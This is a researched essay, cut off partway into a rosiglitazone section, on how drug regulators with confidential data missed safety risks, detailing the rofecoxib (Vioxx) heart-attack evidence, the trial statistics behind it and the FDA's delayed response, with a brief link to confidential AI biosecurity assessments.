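# Drug safety failures that confidential regulatory review missed, and what they imply for AI biosecurity assessments

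## What drug regulators see before people take a new drug

A company needs a government agency's agreement to test a new medicine on people or to sell it. The agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Britain. The European Medicines Agency assesses many of the drugs sold in the European Union. The company, or sponsor, runs the studies and sends the agency the results, many of which other scientists, doctors and patients cannot see at the time. Confidential review is assessment by a body that has the developer's unpublished data when outsiders do not.

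Reviewers with this access still miss serious harm. Of more than 200 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, nearly a third later had a safety event such as a new boxed warning, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017), a news report on a study in the medical journal JAMA. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* puts the share of new drugs that eventually leave the market over serious harms that earlier trials did not detect at about 4%. Companies and government institutes now also confidentially assess whether AI models could help someone cause serious biological harm. These assessors may make some of the same errors as drug reviewers, even with privileged access.

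Regulators had approved the painkiller rofecoxib and the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, and both were on sale while evidence of heart risk built up. TGN1412, an antibody, put six healthy volunteers into intensive care in London in 2006, and BIA 10-2474 killed a volunteer in France in 2016. For those two drugs, regulators had authorized only a first trial in people. They had no human data, so it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of an approval.

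### Permission for a first human trial

In the United States, the sponsor files an Investigational New Drug application. According to the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), it must include a description of the drug's chemistry and manufacture, the laboratory and animal studies, the trial protocol, and information on any previous use in people. For each animal toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of the trial, the sponsor must also supply a full table of the data, so that a reviewer can check the sponsor's summary against the results.

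The file also normally contains the investigator's brochure, in which the sponsor summarises the laboratory and animal data for the doctors who will run the trial. Under European rules, the brochure should be balanced and non-promotional, and should allow a doctor to make an unbiased judgement of benefit and risk, according to EUPATI's *Content of the Investigator’s Brochure*. It is still the sponsor's document, and many of the people who rely on it never see the data tables behind it.

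The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, without explicit approval, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk to the volunteers, a misleading or materially incomplete brochure, and too little information in the application to assess the risk.

Much of the judgement concerns the first dose given to people. Toxicologists give animals a range of doses to find the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest dose at which they see no harm. If rats tolerate 10 and 30 milligrams per kilogram but show liver damage at 100, the NOAEL is 30. The starting dose in people is usually a fraction of the NOAEL, or is set below the MABEL, the lowest dose likely to have any effect in humans. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007)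 describes three difficulties with this approach. Animal doses are often very high, so toxicologists have to extrapolate to lower ones. Scientists may know little about what the drug's target does in the body. Species also differ, sometimes so much that a drug made for a human target barely acts in the test animal. For such a drug, an animal study that finds no harm is weak evidence of safety in people, even if the regulator has a complete file.

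### Approval for sale

When a sponsor applies to sell a drug, it has trials in patients to report, and the file is much larger. The eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA* (New Drug Application) requires reports of every investigation the applicant sponsored, plus any other pertinent information it has obtained from any source, including unpublished papers and foreign data. The applicant must also provide an integrated summary of safety, with an update four months after submission.

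Patient-level data are the most important for catching harm. The sponsor must tabulate the data on each patient in the controlled trials. It must also send the individual case form of everyone who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event, whether or not anyone blamed the drug. Unlike a reader of the published article, a reviewer with these records can count the events again, regroup them, or test an explanation that did not occur to the sponsor.

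Even so, the rules permit gaps in the file. The sponsor may leave out tabulations if the FDA agrees beforehand that they are not pertinent, and the agency will not normally ask for them later in the review. The agency may also waive the case forms for particular studies. Sponsors do not routinely have to send other patient data from uncontrolled studies. These omissions are sensible in such a large submission, but they mean that someone decides what is relevant before the review starts.

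### Who reads the file, and who does not

Agency staff see the most, though a single reviewer may not read everything. US rules divide the review copy into separately bound technical sections, each with the overall summary, so a statistician and a toxicologist can both work carefully and still read different parts of the same application. The agency also keeps a complete archival copy for any reviewer who wants to look beyond their own section.

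For some drugs, the FDA consults an advisory committee of outside experts, which sees less than the agency does. The rules allow the agency to give committee members the sponsor's summary, which is about as detailed as a journal article.

Ethics committees (institutional review boards in the United States) must approve a trial on behalf of its participants, but they are not a second safety agency. In March 2006 the British authorities told their committees that they could generally rely on the MHRA to assess the safety of medicinal trials and need not seek their own expert advice. The Royal Statistical Society worried that this might leave a gap, because ethics committees had to draw on statistical expertise but the MHRA had no matching obligation when it authorised a trial.

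Volunteers receive an information sheet. The Society recommended that volunteers, the ethics committee and the insurers also get a separate document assessing the risk at each dose. The MHRA released the protocol, brochure and assessment report for TGN1412 only after the volunteers had fallen ill, with some passages blanked out for commercial or other confidentiality.

People outside the regulator depend largely on what the sponsor and its investigators publish. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a journal article on celecoxib, a painkiller of the same class as rofecoxib. The article reported that patients taking celecoxib had fewer stomach ulcers after six months than patients taking older drugs. It did not mention the full twelve-month results, which its authors already had and which showed no such advantage. Confidential review exists partly because of episodes like this, and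 an agency with the whole file has an advantage over the journal's readers.

### The terms, in two trials

Merck sponsored two trials to test whether rofecoxib could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and these trials provide examples of most of the statistics used later. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, reconstructed the results from company documents that emerged in litigation. Kronmal had worked for a plaintiff's lawyer, but the figures below come from Merck's own statistician.

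An endpoint is the outcome a trial is designed to measure. In the larger trial, it was the onset of Alzheimer's disease in people with mild cognitive impairment. Investigators tracked deaths as part of safety monitoring, but they did not choose the trial's size to measure them. The problem is worse when the endpoint is a stand-in, such as a blood-sugar reading. According to the National Academies, stand-ins usually provide little information about safety.

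A comparator is what researchers measure the drug against, which in these trials is a placebo. A placebo group shows how often an event happens without the drug. If the comparator is another active drug, the trial can show a difference between the two but not which drug caused it.

Relative risk is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other. In the smaller trial 13 of 346 patients on rofecoxib died, against 3 of 346 on placebo, a relative risk of about 4.3. (Merck's statistician calculated a hazard ratio, a close cousin that also takes account of when people died, and got 4.43.)

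A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, by convention at the 95% level. For that hazard ratio, the interval ran from 1.26 to 15.53. All of it lies above 1, which would mean no difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval is so wide that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A pooled analysis combines studies to get a firmer answer. The larger trial had 21 deaths among 723 patients on rofecoxib and 9 among 732 on placebo. Together, the two trials gave a hazard ratio for death of 2.99, with a confidence interval from 1.55 to 5.77. This estimate was lower and much less uncertain than the one from the smaller trial alone. Pooling can also expose an effect that no single trial was large enough to show.

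### What an absence of cases proves

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared by Europe, Japan and the United States, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It calls for about 1,500 people to have taken such a drug before approval, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. Practice was already close to this. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* cites a median of 1,480 people for successful British applications between 1987 and 1989, and finds only a marginal increase since.

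Suppose none of those 1,500 people suffers liver failure. The true rate need not be zero. If it is *p*, the chance that any one patient escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* patients escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

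With 1,500 patients, the bound is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. A drug could cause liver failure at that rate, which would mean 2,000 cases among a million users, without a single case appearing in its trials. For the 100 patients who should be treated for a year under the guideline, the bound is 3%. A first human trial is too small for the shortcut, but the full equation still works. If six volunteers take a dose and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 39%.

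The calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed a case. When someone claims that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

Harms that resemble ordinary illness are harder still to detect. According to FDA guidance from 2005, severe liver injury so rarely happens by itself that a few well-documented cases are alarming even without a control group. The guidance contrasts this with sudden death in patients who already have heart disease, where only a comparison of rates can show an increase. Suppose there were 24 heart attacks among 1,500 people on a drug and 16 among 1,500 on placebo. The relative risk would be 1.5, but the confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 2.8, and a reviewer could reasonably attribute the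 difference to chance. If the increase were real, it would mean about 5,300 extra heart attacks per million users over the same period, which is well above 1 in 500. A trial programme of the standard size could not settle whether that excess existed.

Under the international guideline, trials before approval are not expected to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the FDA accepts that no database could be large enough to reveal every safety problem. Approving drugs on data from a few thousand patients or fewer makes some misses unavoidable.

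### Where the warning was

Safety failures that regulatory review missed differ in whether a warning was available when the reviewers made their decision. The warning may have been in the file, in a table, a case report or a line of the brochure. It may not have been stated anywhere, but a reviewer could have worked it out with the methods of the time by recounting events, combining trials or comparing documents. Or nobody, including the sponsor, may have known of the danger, because nobody had done the study that would have revealed it. Giving the file to more readers might have helped in the first two cases, but not in the third.

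"Derivable" is the hardest category to apply fairly, because almost any disaster looks derivable to someone who already knows which calculation to run. The test has to be whether a competent reviewer had reason to run that calculation.

A regulator's review also depends on whether the company's file is complete. In April 2001 Merck's statistician produced the pooled analysis of deaths by intention to treat, which counts patients in their assigned group even if they stop taking the drug. In July Merck sent the FDA a different tally, with 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo. For the larger trial, this tally apparently left out deaths more than 14 days after the last dose. Psaty and Kronmal grant that counting only patients on treatment can be the more sensitive method when a drug causes harm while people are taking it. However, that method misses harm that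 persists after they stop. The July figures give a relative risk of death on rofecoxib of about 1.7, with a confidence interval that just includes 1.

In December 2001, FDA reviewers wrote to Merck about the excess of deaths in the smaller trial and asked whether the safety monitoring board knew. Merck replied that the continuing trial had no such board, and that the differences were "most consistent with chance fluctuations". Merck did not send the FDA the intention-to-treat data until 2003, and then without detailed analysis or comment. Until then, Merck had a clear warning, but the FDA could work out only part of it from the less clear data it had. Judging what reviewers missed therefore requires knowing what the sponsor had sent them, and when.

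## Rofecoxib (Vioxx) and the heart attacks in a stomach-safety trial

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until September 2004. It relieved arthritis pain about as well as older painkillers, and Merck developed it because it promised to be safer for the stomach. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford physician, and his colleagues had estimated that stomach bleeding from the older drugs killed 16,500 Americans a year. About 20 million Americans took rofecoxib. For more than four of the drug's five years on the market, the FDA had the results of a large trial in which heart attacks were five times as common on rofecoxib as on naproxen, an older painkiller.

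### How the drug could cause clots

Painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. The body uses COX-1 to protect the stomach lining, which is why these drugs can cause ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1. When the FDA (1999) announced rofecoxib's approval, it said it hoped drugs of this type would have fewer stomach side effects.

The same selectivity could promote clots, as *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) explains. Platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which makes them clump together and narrows blood vessels. The body uses COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which has the opposite effects. Aspirin helps prevent heart attacks because it permanently disables the COX-1 in platelets. Rofecoxib reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane, which tips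 the balance towards clotting.

In November 1996, Merck's scientists predicted that patients on rofecoxib would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug. By April 1998, they also knew of evidence that drugs of this type reduce prostacyclin. Bruce Psaty, the epidemiologist who later reconstructed the deaths in Merck's Alzheimer's trials, described both in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004).

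A drug that removes a defence against clotting leaves patients worse off than if they had taken nothing, whereas a drug that merely lacks aspirin's benefit does not. Merck and its critics argued for years about which description fitted rofecoxib, and they needed a comparison with placebo to settle it.

Merck's scientists also saw that the design of their trials would affect what they found. In emails from early 1997, they discussed excluding people with weak hearts and whether to allow aspirin, which many arthritis patients take. If they allowed it, rofecoxib's advantage for the stomach might disappear, but if they banned it, the rofecoxib patients might have more heart attacks, which one scientist wrote would "kill the drug". Singh read these emails for the Senate committee and thought Merck had tried to keep the heart problem from showing up in the trials. That seems fair about excluding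 people with weak hearts, since they would take the drug once it was on sale. It seems less fair about aspirin, because banning it is a natural way to isolate a painkiller's own effect on the stomach and, by the scientist's own reasoning, made an excess of heart attacks easier to see.

### The file in May 1999

Merck applied for approval in November 1998, according to Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*. The FDA gave the application a six-month priority review because of the drug's expected benefit to the stomach, and approved the drug on 20 May 1999.

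The file was large for its time, covering 58 studies and 5,771 patients, of whom 3,629 had taken rofecoxib. About 750 had taken a usual dose for more than a year, well above the 100 recommended in the international guideline. But most patients had taken the drug only briefly. According to Karha and Topol, the trials behind the approval lasted three to six months and enrolled people at low risk of heart disease. Many of the studies excluded anyone on aspirin.

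The FDA's medical reviewer, Maria Lourdes Villalba, knew that rofecoxib might promote clotting and looked for the effect. In the six-week studies, 1 of 412 patients on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 12 of 1,631 on rofecoxib, a relative risk of about 3. This was a weak signal, a pattern that suggests harm without establishing it. If rofecoxib had no effect and the 13 events fell at random among the 2,043 patients, the placebo group would have had one event or none about 23% of the time. The Pink Sheet Daily's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review* adds that differences in dose and length of treatment made the few events harder to interpret. Villalba concluded that she could not say with certainty whether the drug raised the risk. "A larger database will be needed to answer this and other safety comparison questions," she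 wrote.

There were other hints, including a Merck trial known as study 090, which David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, dated to before the approval. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH* (Graham, 2004) puts the increase in heart attacks in that trial at nearly sevenfold, on a low dose. In 1998 a Merck scientist compared rofecoxib patients with people taking no drug in the company's other trials, and found that serious heart problems were more than twice as common among the women on rofecoxib. Comparisons across separate trials are unreliable, because the patients may differ in other ways, but Singh did not know of Merck ever making this one public.

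Sandra Kweder, the acting head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, defended the approval at the Senate hearing transcribed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005). She said that reviewers had examined the heart data very closely and shared them with an advisory committee. She called the concern theoretical and said it was reassuring to see no evidence of a risk among 5,000 patients.

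The last point is weak. A trial programme of that size cannot rule out a moderate increase in something as common as heart attacks, as Villalba had written. That did not oblige the FDA to refuse approval, since drugs often go on sale with open safety questions and Merck had already started a much larger trial. Singh thought the agency should have either waited, because the drug was no more effective than nearly 30 others on the market, or granted a conditional approval that required Merck to finish large safety studies by a set date. Instead, the FDA approved the drug without such a condition and relied on trials Merck was running for other purposes to answer the question its own reviewer had raised.

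### VIGOR

The larger trial was VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), which Merck began in January 1999. The investigators randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take either 50 milligrams of rofecoxib a day (4,047 people) or 500 milligrams of naproxen twice a day (4,029 people), and followed them for about nine months. They excluded people who took aspirin or had recently had heart trouble. The endpoint was serious trouble in the upper digestive tract, such as bleeding, a perforation, an obstruction or an ulcer with symptoms.

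The trial tested rofecoxib at 50 milligrams, twice the maximum for long-term use given in Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001). Kweder explained that stomach damage from these drugs rises with the dose, so if 50 milligrams proved gentler than naproxen, doctors could be confident about the lower doses too. The same reasoning does not work for a harm, because an excess of heart attacks at 50 milligrams might not persist at 25. The FDA spent the next four years unsure whether it did.

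Patients on rofecoxib had fewer stomach events than patients on naproxen, 2.1 against 4.5 per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). But they had more heart attacks, 0.74 against 0.15 per 100 patient-years. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths together was 1.30 on rofecoxib and 0.67 on naproxen.

Psaty calculated from these rates that if 1,000 such patients took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year, they would have 24 fewer stomach events, about eight of them serious, and six more heart attacks. People usually recover from the stomach events, but about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal. Singh noted that rofecoxib patients also had more serious adverse events of all kinds and more hospital admissions, which the published article did not mention.

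People who later took rofecoxib were at much greater risk than those in the trial. In one study, 42% had a history of major cardiovascular disease. Naproxen users in the community had 1.16 heart attacks per 100 patient-years, about eight times the rate in VIGOR. At that rate, a drug that only doubled the risk would cause about 12 extra heart attacks a year per 1,000 patients. That is more than the eight serious stomach events rofecoxib would prevent, if its benefit to the stomach stayed the same.

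Accounts differ on how well Merck had prepared to count heart attacks. Singh said the protocol had specified clotting events in advance, but Psaty said it had not identified cardiovascular events as a safety outcome at the start. Karha and Topol agreed with Psaty and added that the trial had no prespecified adjudication, in which assigned experts decide whether each event counts. They said the published figures were too low as a result, and that FDA reviewers found more events when they went through the raw data.

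### The naproxen explanation

The investigators published VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. They reported the stomach results for rofecoxib relative to naproxen but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, writing that these were less common on naproxen, with a relative risk of 0.2. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, finds no good reason for the reversal and argues that it obscured the fact that heart attacks were five times as common on rofecoxib. The reversal did suit the article's explanation that naproxen had protected the heart as aspirin does.

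The idea was reasonable, since naproxen does act on platelets. Whether it was enough is a matter of arithmetic. VIGOR measured a single ratio that depends on two unknown quantities:

relative risk in VIGOR = (rofecoxib's risk ÷ risk on no drug) ÷ (naproxen's risk ÷ risk on no drug)

The left side is about 5. If rofecoxib was harmless, the first bracket is 1 and the second must be 0.2, so naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks. In 1996, Merck's scientists assumed that aspirin prevents 25 to 30%. Observational studies later suggested 15 to 20% for naproxen, and some found no effect. If naproxen prevented 30%, the second bracket is 0.7, and rofecoxib must have multiplied the risk by 3.5.

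Chance could have exaggerated the excess, because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks. The FDA counted 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib against those 4, which gives a relative risk with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.7 to 15. If naproxen protected against heart attacks as well as aspirin does, it would produce a ratio of only 1.4, which is below that interval. Merck had a slightly better case on the wider count of clotting events, for which Karha and Topol show a relative risk of 2.38 and an interval from 1.39 to 4.00. Naproxen could account for that whole difference only if it was as protective as aspirin and the true ratio was at the very bottom of the interval.

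VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Researchers can hardly leave people with painful arthritis on placebo for a year, so the placebo data had to come from trials of rofecoxib for other conditions. Karha and Topol allow that naproxen may have some protective effect, but that would still leave most of the excess heart attacks unexplained.

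### Three missing heart attacks

The article omitted three heart attacks in the rofecoxib group. In December 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern" and gave the relative risk of heart attack as 4.25 without the three cases and 5.00 with them. There were four heart attacks in the naproxen group, so those ratios correspond to 17 and 20 in the rofecoxib group.

The article's authors replied that the three heart attacks had occurred after the trial's cut-off date for cardiovascular events. The cut-off for stomach events was a month later. This was a serious flaw, because for the last month the investigators kept counting the events that rofecoxib was likely to prevent but not those that it might cause. Readers of the article could not have known this. Two of the authors from Merck knew about the extra heart attacks, and by Berman's account the editors had learned of them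 in 2001.

The FDA's medical reviewer had counted all 20 heart attacks among rofecoxib patients more than four years before the journal corrected the count for its readers. The reviewer reported a rate of 0.74 heart attacks per 100 patient-years for the advisory meeting in February 2001. The 4,047 rofecoxib patients were followed for an average of eight months, or about 2,700 patient-years in total, so that rate corresponds to 20 heart attacks. Seventeen would have given a rate of 0.63.

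The omission also did not change the main result much. Even with only 17 heart attacks counted, the confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 13. The missing cases are a good reason to distrust the article, but they cannot explain what the FDA did next.

### Fourteen months to change a label

Merck sent the FDA the VIGOR data on 29 June 2000, seeking to remove the standard stomach warning from the label and add rheumatoid arthritis to the drug's approved uses. FDA staff reviewed the data until December. Villalba concluded that heart attacks and other clotting events were more common on rofecoxib than on naproxen. Shari Targum, an FDA cardiology reviewer, pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported Merck's explanation. She wrote that naproxen "would be the preferred drug" on cardiovascular safety.

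On 8 February 2001 the FDA put the question to its Arthritis Advisory Committee, with two cardiologists added. One of them, Steven Nissen, said there was an unequivocal increase in heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. He then suggested that naproxen's protective effect explained at least part of the increase, and compared the naproxen group with aspirin users in a recently published trial. The chairman warned that this evidence was weaker than the rest. When the committee discussed whether Merck should do more studies, another member remarked that "further studies are always warranted". Berman thinks this remark helped the committee avoid demanding any particular study.

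Berman also reports that seven of the ten invited experts had financial or other interests in the companies concerned. That is a fair worry about the committee, but it does not explain Nissen's behaviour well, because later in 2001 he published an analysis with Debabrata Mukherjee and Eric Topol that drew attention to the heart attacks and called for a trial to test for them. They found that 0.74% of rofecoxib patients had a heart attack each year, compared with 0.52% of people on placebo in several prevention trials. This was another comparison across trials, so it was weak evidence by itself. But Topol explains in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that they worked from data the FDA had released for the meeting. Outsiders with part of the file thus took only a few months to call for a trial that the FDA had not required.

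The FDA looked for more evidence, as Kweder told the Senate Finance Committee. A three-month trial in about 6,000 people with osteoarthritis compared a lower dose of rofecoxib with naproxen, and very few participants had cardiovascular events. In Merck's two Alzheimer's trials, rofecoxib patients had no more heart attacks than placebo patients. The agency took these results as reasons not to apply VIGOR's findings to ordinary doses. The Alzheimer's trials were good evidence because they had a placebo group, but the three-month trial was much weaker because so few events allow only a rough estimate of their rate.

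Meanwhile, Merck was telling doctors that rofecoxib had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". In September 2001 the FDA division that oversees drug marketing wrote to Merck, calling this claim "simply incomprehensible" given the VIGOR results.

The label changed on 11 April 2002, 14 months after the meeting and 22 months after Merck had sent in the results. Kweder agreed that this was much longer than usual, and said a change normally took several months at most. Part of the delay came from waiting for more data, and part from a legal requirement that the FDA negotiate the label's wording with the company. Targum had recommended a warning, but the new label listed the heart attacks under "Precautions", a less prominent heading. Kweder said that the distinction was not very useful and that the agency was about to merge the two sections. The label also advised against long-term use of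 the 50-milligram dose, but according to Graham, doctors went on prescribing that dose just as often.

The label also contained reassurance. Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Vioxx CV Precaution Mitigated By Data Showing Similar Placebo CV Risk* (2002) reports Merck's view that two placebo-controlled studies, the Alzheimer's trials, tempered the new precaution. The label gave their heart attack results but did not mention that almost twice as many patients had died on rofecoxib as on placebo. The FDA knew of that excess from Merck's July 2001 tally but did not yet know of the larger excess in Merck's own pooled analysis.

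### APPROVe and the withdrawal

None of these trials had heart attacks as its endpoint. Merck announced a 30,000-patient study in November 2001 but never started it. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) lists in its contents a protocol, developed by the company in 2002, for a study of cardiovascular outcomes. *The New York Times* later reported on a slide prepared for Merck executives that gave this reason for not running such a study: "At present, there is no compelling marketing need".

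Other researchers studied medical records. Graham worked with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente on data from 1.4 million people. People on high-dose rofecoxib had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death of those taking celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug, and people on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk. Most of the studies that Karha and Topol list found an increase in cardiovascular events, but one with 12,156 rofecoxib users found no increase in heart attacks. In studies like these, doctors and patients choose the drug, so the people who take it may differ from those who do not. Merck dismissed the unfavourable studies as flawed.

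The answer came from APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial testing whether rofecoxib stopped benign growths in the bowel from returning. From February 2000, investigators randomly assigned 1,287 people to 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, an ordinary dose, and 1,299 to placebo rather than naproxen. They planned to treat both groups for three years.

Psaty gave the rates of heart attack or stroke as 1.08 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.48 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.25 (confidence interval 1.24 to 4.08). The investigators' 2005 article counted a wider range of clotting events and gave a relative risk of about 1.9, so both analyses showed roughly double the risk on rofecoxib.

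The trial's independent safety board notified Merck on 24 September 2004, and the company withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September. The FDA had not asked for the withdrawal. Merck met agency officials two days before the announcement to tell them of its decision.

Merck stressed that the risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. If so, the short trials before approval could never have shown it. But Karha and Topol reported that the two groups in VIGOR had begun to diverge within 30 days. Psaty told the senators that nobody could say with confidence when the risk began, even with the APPROVe data. With so few events in the early months, the two groups' event curves could easily have looked alike while the risk was already higher.

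Kweder credited the FDA's insistence on long-term trials for the discovery, and said that APPROVe was the first trial to show a difference between rofecoxib and placebo. Singh called it a "lucky break", because Merck had not designed the trial to detect heart attacks. Both accounts can be true, because the agency encouraged Merck to watch for heart attacks in trials it was running anyway, and one of them happened to be long enough to show the difference.

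In April 2005 the FDA concluded that all three COX-2 drugs approved in the United States raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events compared with placebo (Jenkins and Seligman, *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*).

### When the risk became visible

In 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues examined whether the completed trials could have shown the risk sooner. They used a cumulative pooled analysis, which adds trials in date order and recalculates the result each time. They concluded that an increased risk of heart attack "was evident from 2000 onwards", a finding Psaty quoted to the Senate Finance Committee. By the end of 2000, the combined relative risk was about 2.3. However, VIGOR supplied a large share of the heart attacks, so someone who believed the naproxen explanation could still have objected.

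Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided that objection in 2009 by pooling only Merck's placebo-controlled trials. They dated the increase in clotting events and deaths to June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. The increase at that point was about 35%, with a confidence interval that just touched 1. That would have justified demanding a proper trial, though perhaps not banning a drug. The result of pooling a small number of events also depends heavily on the method, as the dispute over rosiglitazone showed.

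Both analyses benefited from hindsight, and Ross and colleagues benefited more because they used company data that came out in litigation. But the FDA's reviewers already had reason to do the calculation, because they had a biological mechanism, Villalba's request for more data and a fivefold excess of heart attacks in a large trial.

### How many people it harmed

Graham told the Senate that his study with Kaiser suggested rofecoxib had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, a figure he considered extremely conservative. Using the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and thought that 30 to 40% of those people had probably died. That would mean about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

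Kweder replied that these were "not real deaths" but the output of a mathematical model that relied on assumptions. She added that the death rates in VIGOR's two groups were equal, and that rofecoxib was the only drug of its kind with a clear benefit to the stomach.

Kweder was right that the number is uncertain, partly because the studies used different comparators. The Kaiser study compared rofecoxib with celecoxib, which the FDA later found to be risky too, so the lower estimate is probably too low. VIGOR compared it with naproxen, and if naproxen protects the heart even a little, an estimate based on VIGOR is too high. APPROVe has neither problem, but its participants had no history of heart disease, unlike many of the drug's users. Her point about deaths in VIGOR is less persuasive. The trial was too small and too short to provide much evidence about deaths, and the Alzheimer's trials,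 which had a placebo group, showed more deaths among patients taking rofecoxib.

Graham's higher range works out to 4,400 to 7,000 extra cases per million users, based on 20 million users. An individual doctor would not have noticed them among the heart attacks that older people with arthritis have anyway.

Graham also described how the agency had treated his work. When he concluded in August 2004 that patients should not take the high dose, the director of the Office of New Drugs suggested that he change this, because the FDA was "not contemplating" such a warning. On 22 September, eight days before the withdrawal, a manager in his own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Graham thought it a conflict of interest that the office that had approved rofecoxib also decided what to do about its risks. He also objected that the FDA, which protected patients by requiring 95% certainty that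 a drug works before approving it, then protected the drug by requiring 95% certainty of harm before acting. Kweder said that this did not match the agency she knew and that scientists there disagreed all the time, but she told the senators that she had no objection to an independent safety office.

### What Congress changed, and where the warning was

In the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, Congress gave the FDA much stronger powers over drugs already on sale, though it did not create an independent office. The agency can now order a company to run a safety study or trial after approval. It can also order a label change after a short fixed period for discussion. The act required the FDA to build a system for monitoring drug safety in large sets of health records, much as Graham had done with Kaiser, and required companies to publish more of their trial results.

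With these powers, the agency could have imposed a warning in the spring of 2001 and ordered the trial that Merck never ran, but it would still have had to choose to use them. According to Graham, six weeks before the withdrawal, the managers responsible for rofecoxib did not think the drug had an outstanding safety problem.

The rofecoxib case was mainly a failure to act on a harm that FDA reviewers had already seen. In May 1999 nobody knew that the drug caused heart attacks, because nobody had done a trial that could show it. Villalba had noted this gap in writing, so the agency knew about it. By February 2001 the file contained evidence of the risk at the high dose, including all 20 heart attacks, and the agency's reviewers had interpreted it correctly. The risk at ordinary doses could be inferred from about the same time, by pooling the trials and checking how much protection naproxen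 would have had to provide. That analysis would have justified ordering a trial. The full data on deaths in the Alzheimer's studies would have strengthened the case, but only Merck had them until 2003.

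## Rosiglitazone (Avandia) and a risk no single trial could show

Rosiglitazone is a diabetes drug that SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sold as Avandia. The case against it came from combining the results of dozens of trials, some of which had recorded no heart attacks. Nobody had a single large trial with an obvious excess of heart attacks, like the VIGOR trial that FDA reviewers could point to for rofecoxib, and experts still disagree about the size of the risk. Annual sales of rosiglitazone reached about $3.3 billion in 2006, according to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

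### Approval on blood sugar

People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to insulin, so sugar builds up in their blood. Rosiglitazone makes the body more sensitive to insulin by activating a receptor that affects dozens of genes. The main trials measured the drug's effectiveness by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In two 26-week trials, the higher dose lowered HbA1c by about 1.5 percentage points compared with placebo, according to the European Medicines Agency's account of its review, *Scientific Discussion* (2004).

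Patients take diabetes drugs to avoid blindness, kidney failure, amputations and heart attacks, and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, stands in for all of these. That works only if lower blood sugar prevents these outcomes and the drug does nothing else to cause them. Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, pointed out that lowering blood sugar reliably protects small blood vessels but has an unpredictable effect on large arteries. More than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes are cardiovascular. Rosiglitazone also had effects that could harm the heart but don't show up in an HbA1c reading. It caused weight gain and fluid retention, and at the higher dose it raised LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by 18.6%.

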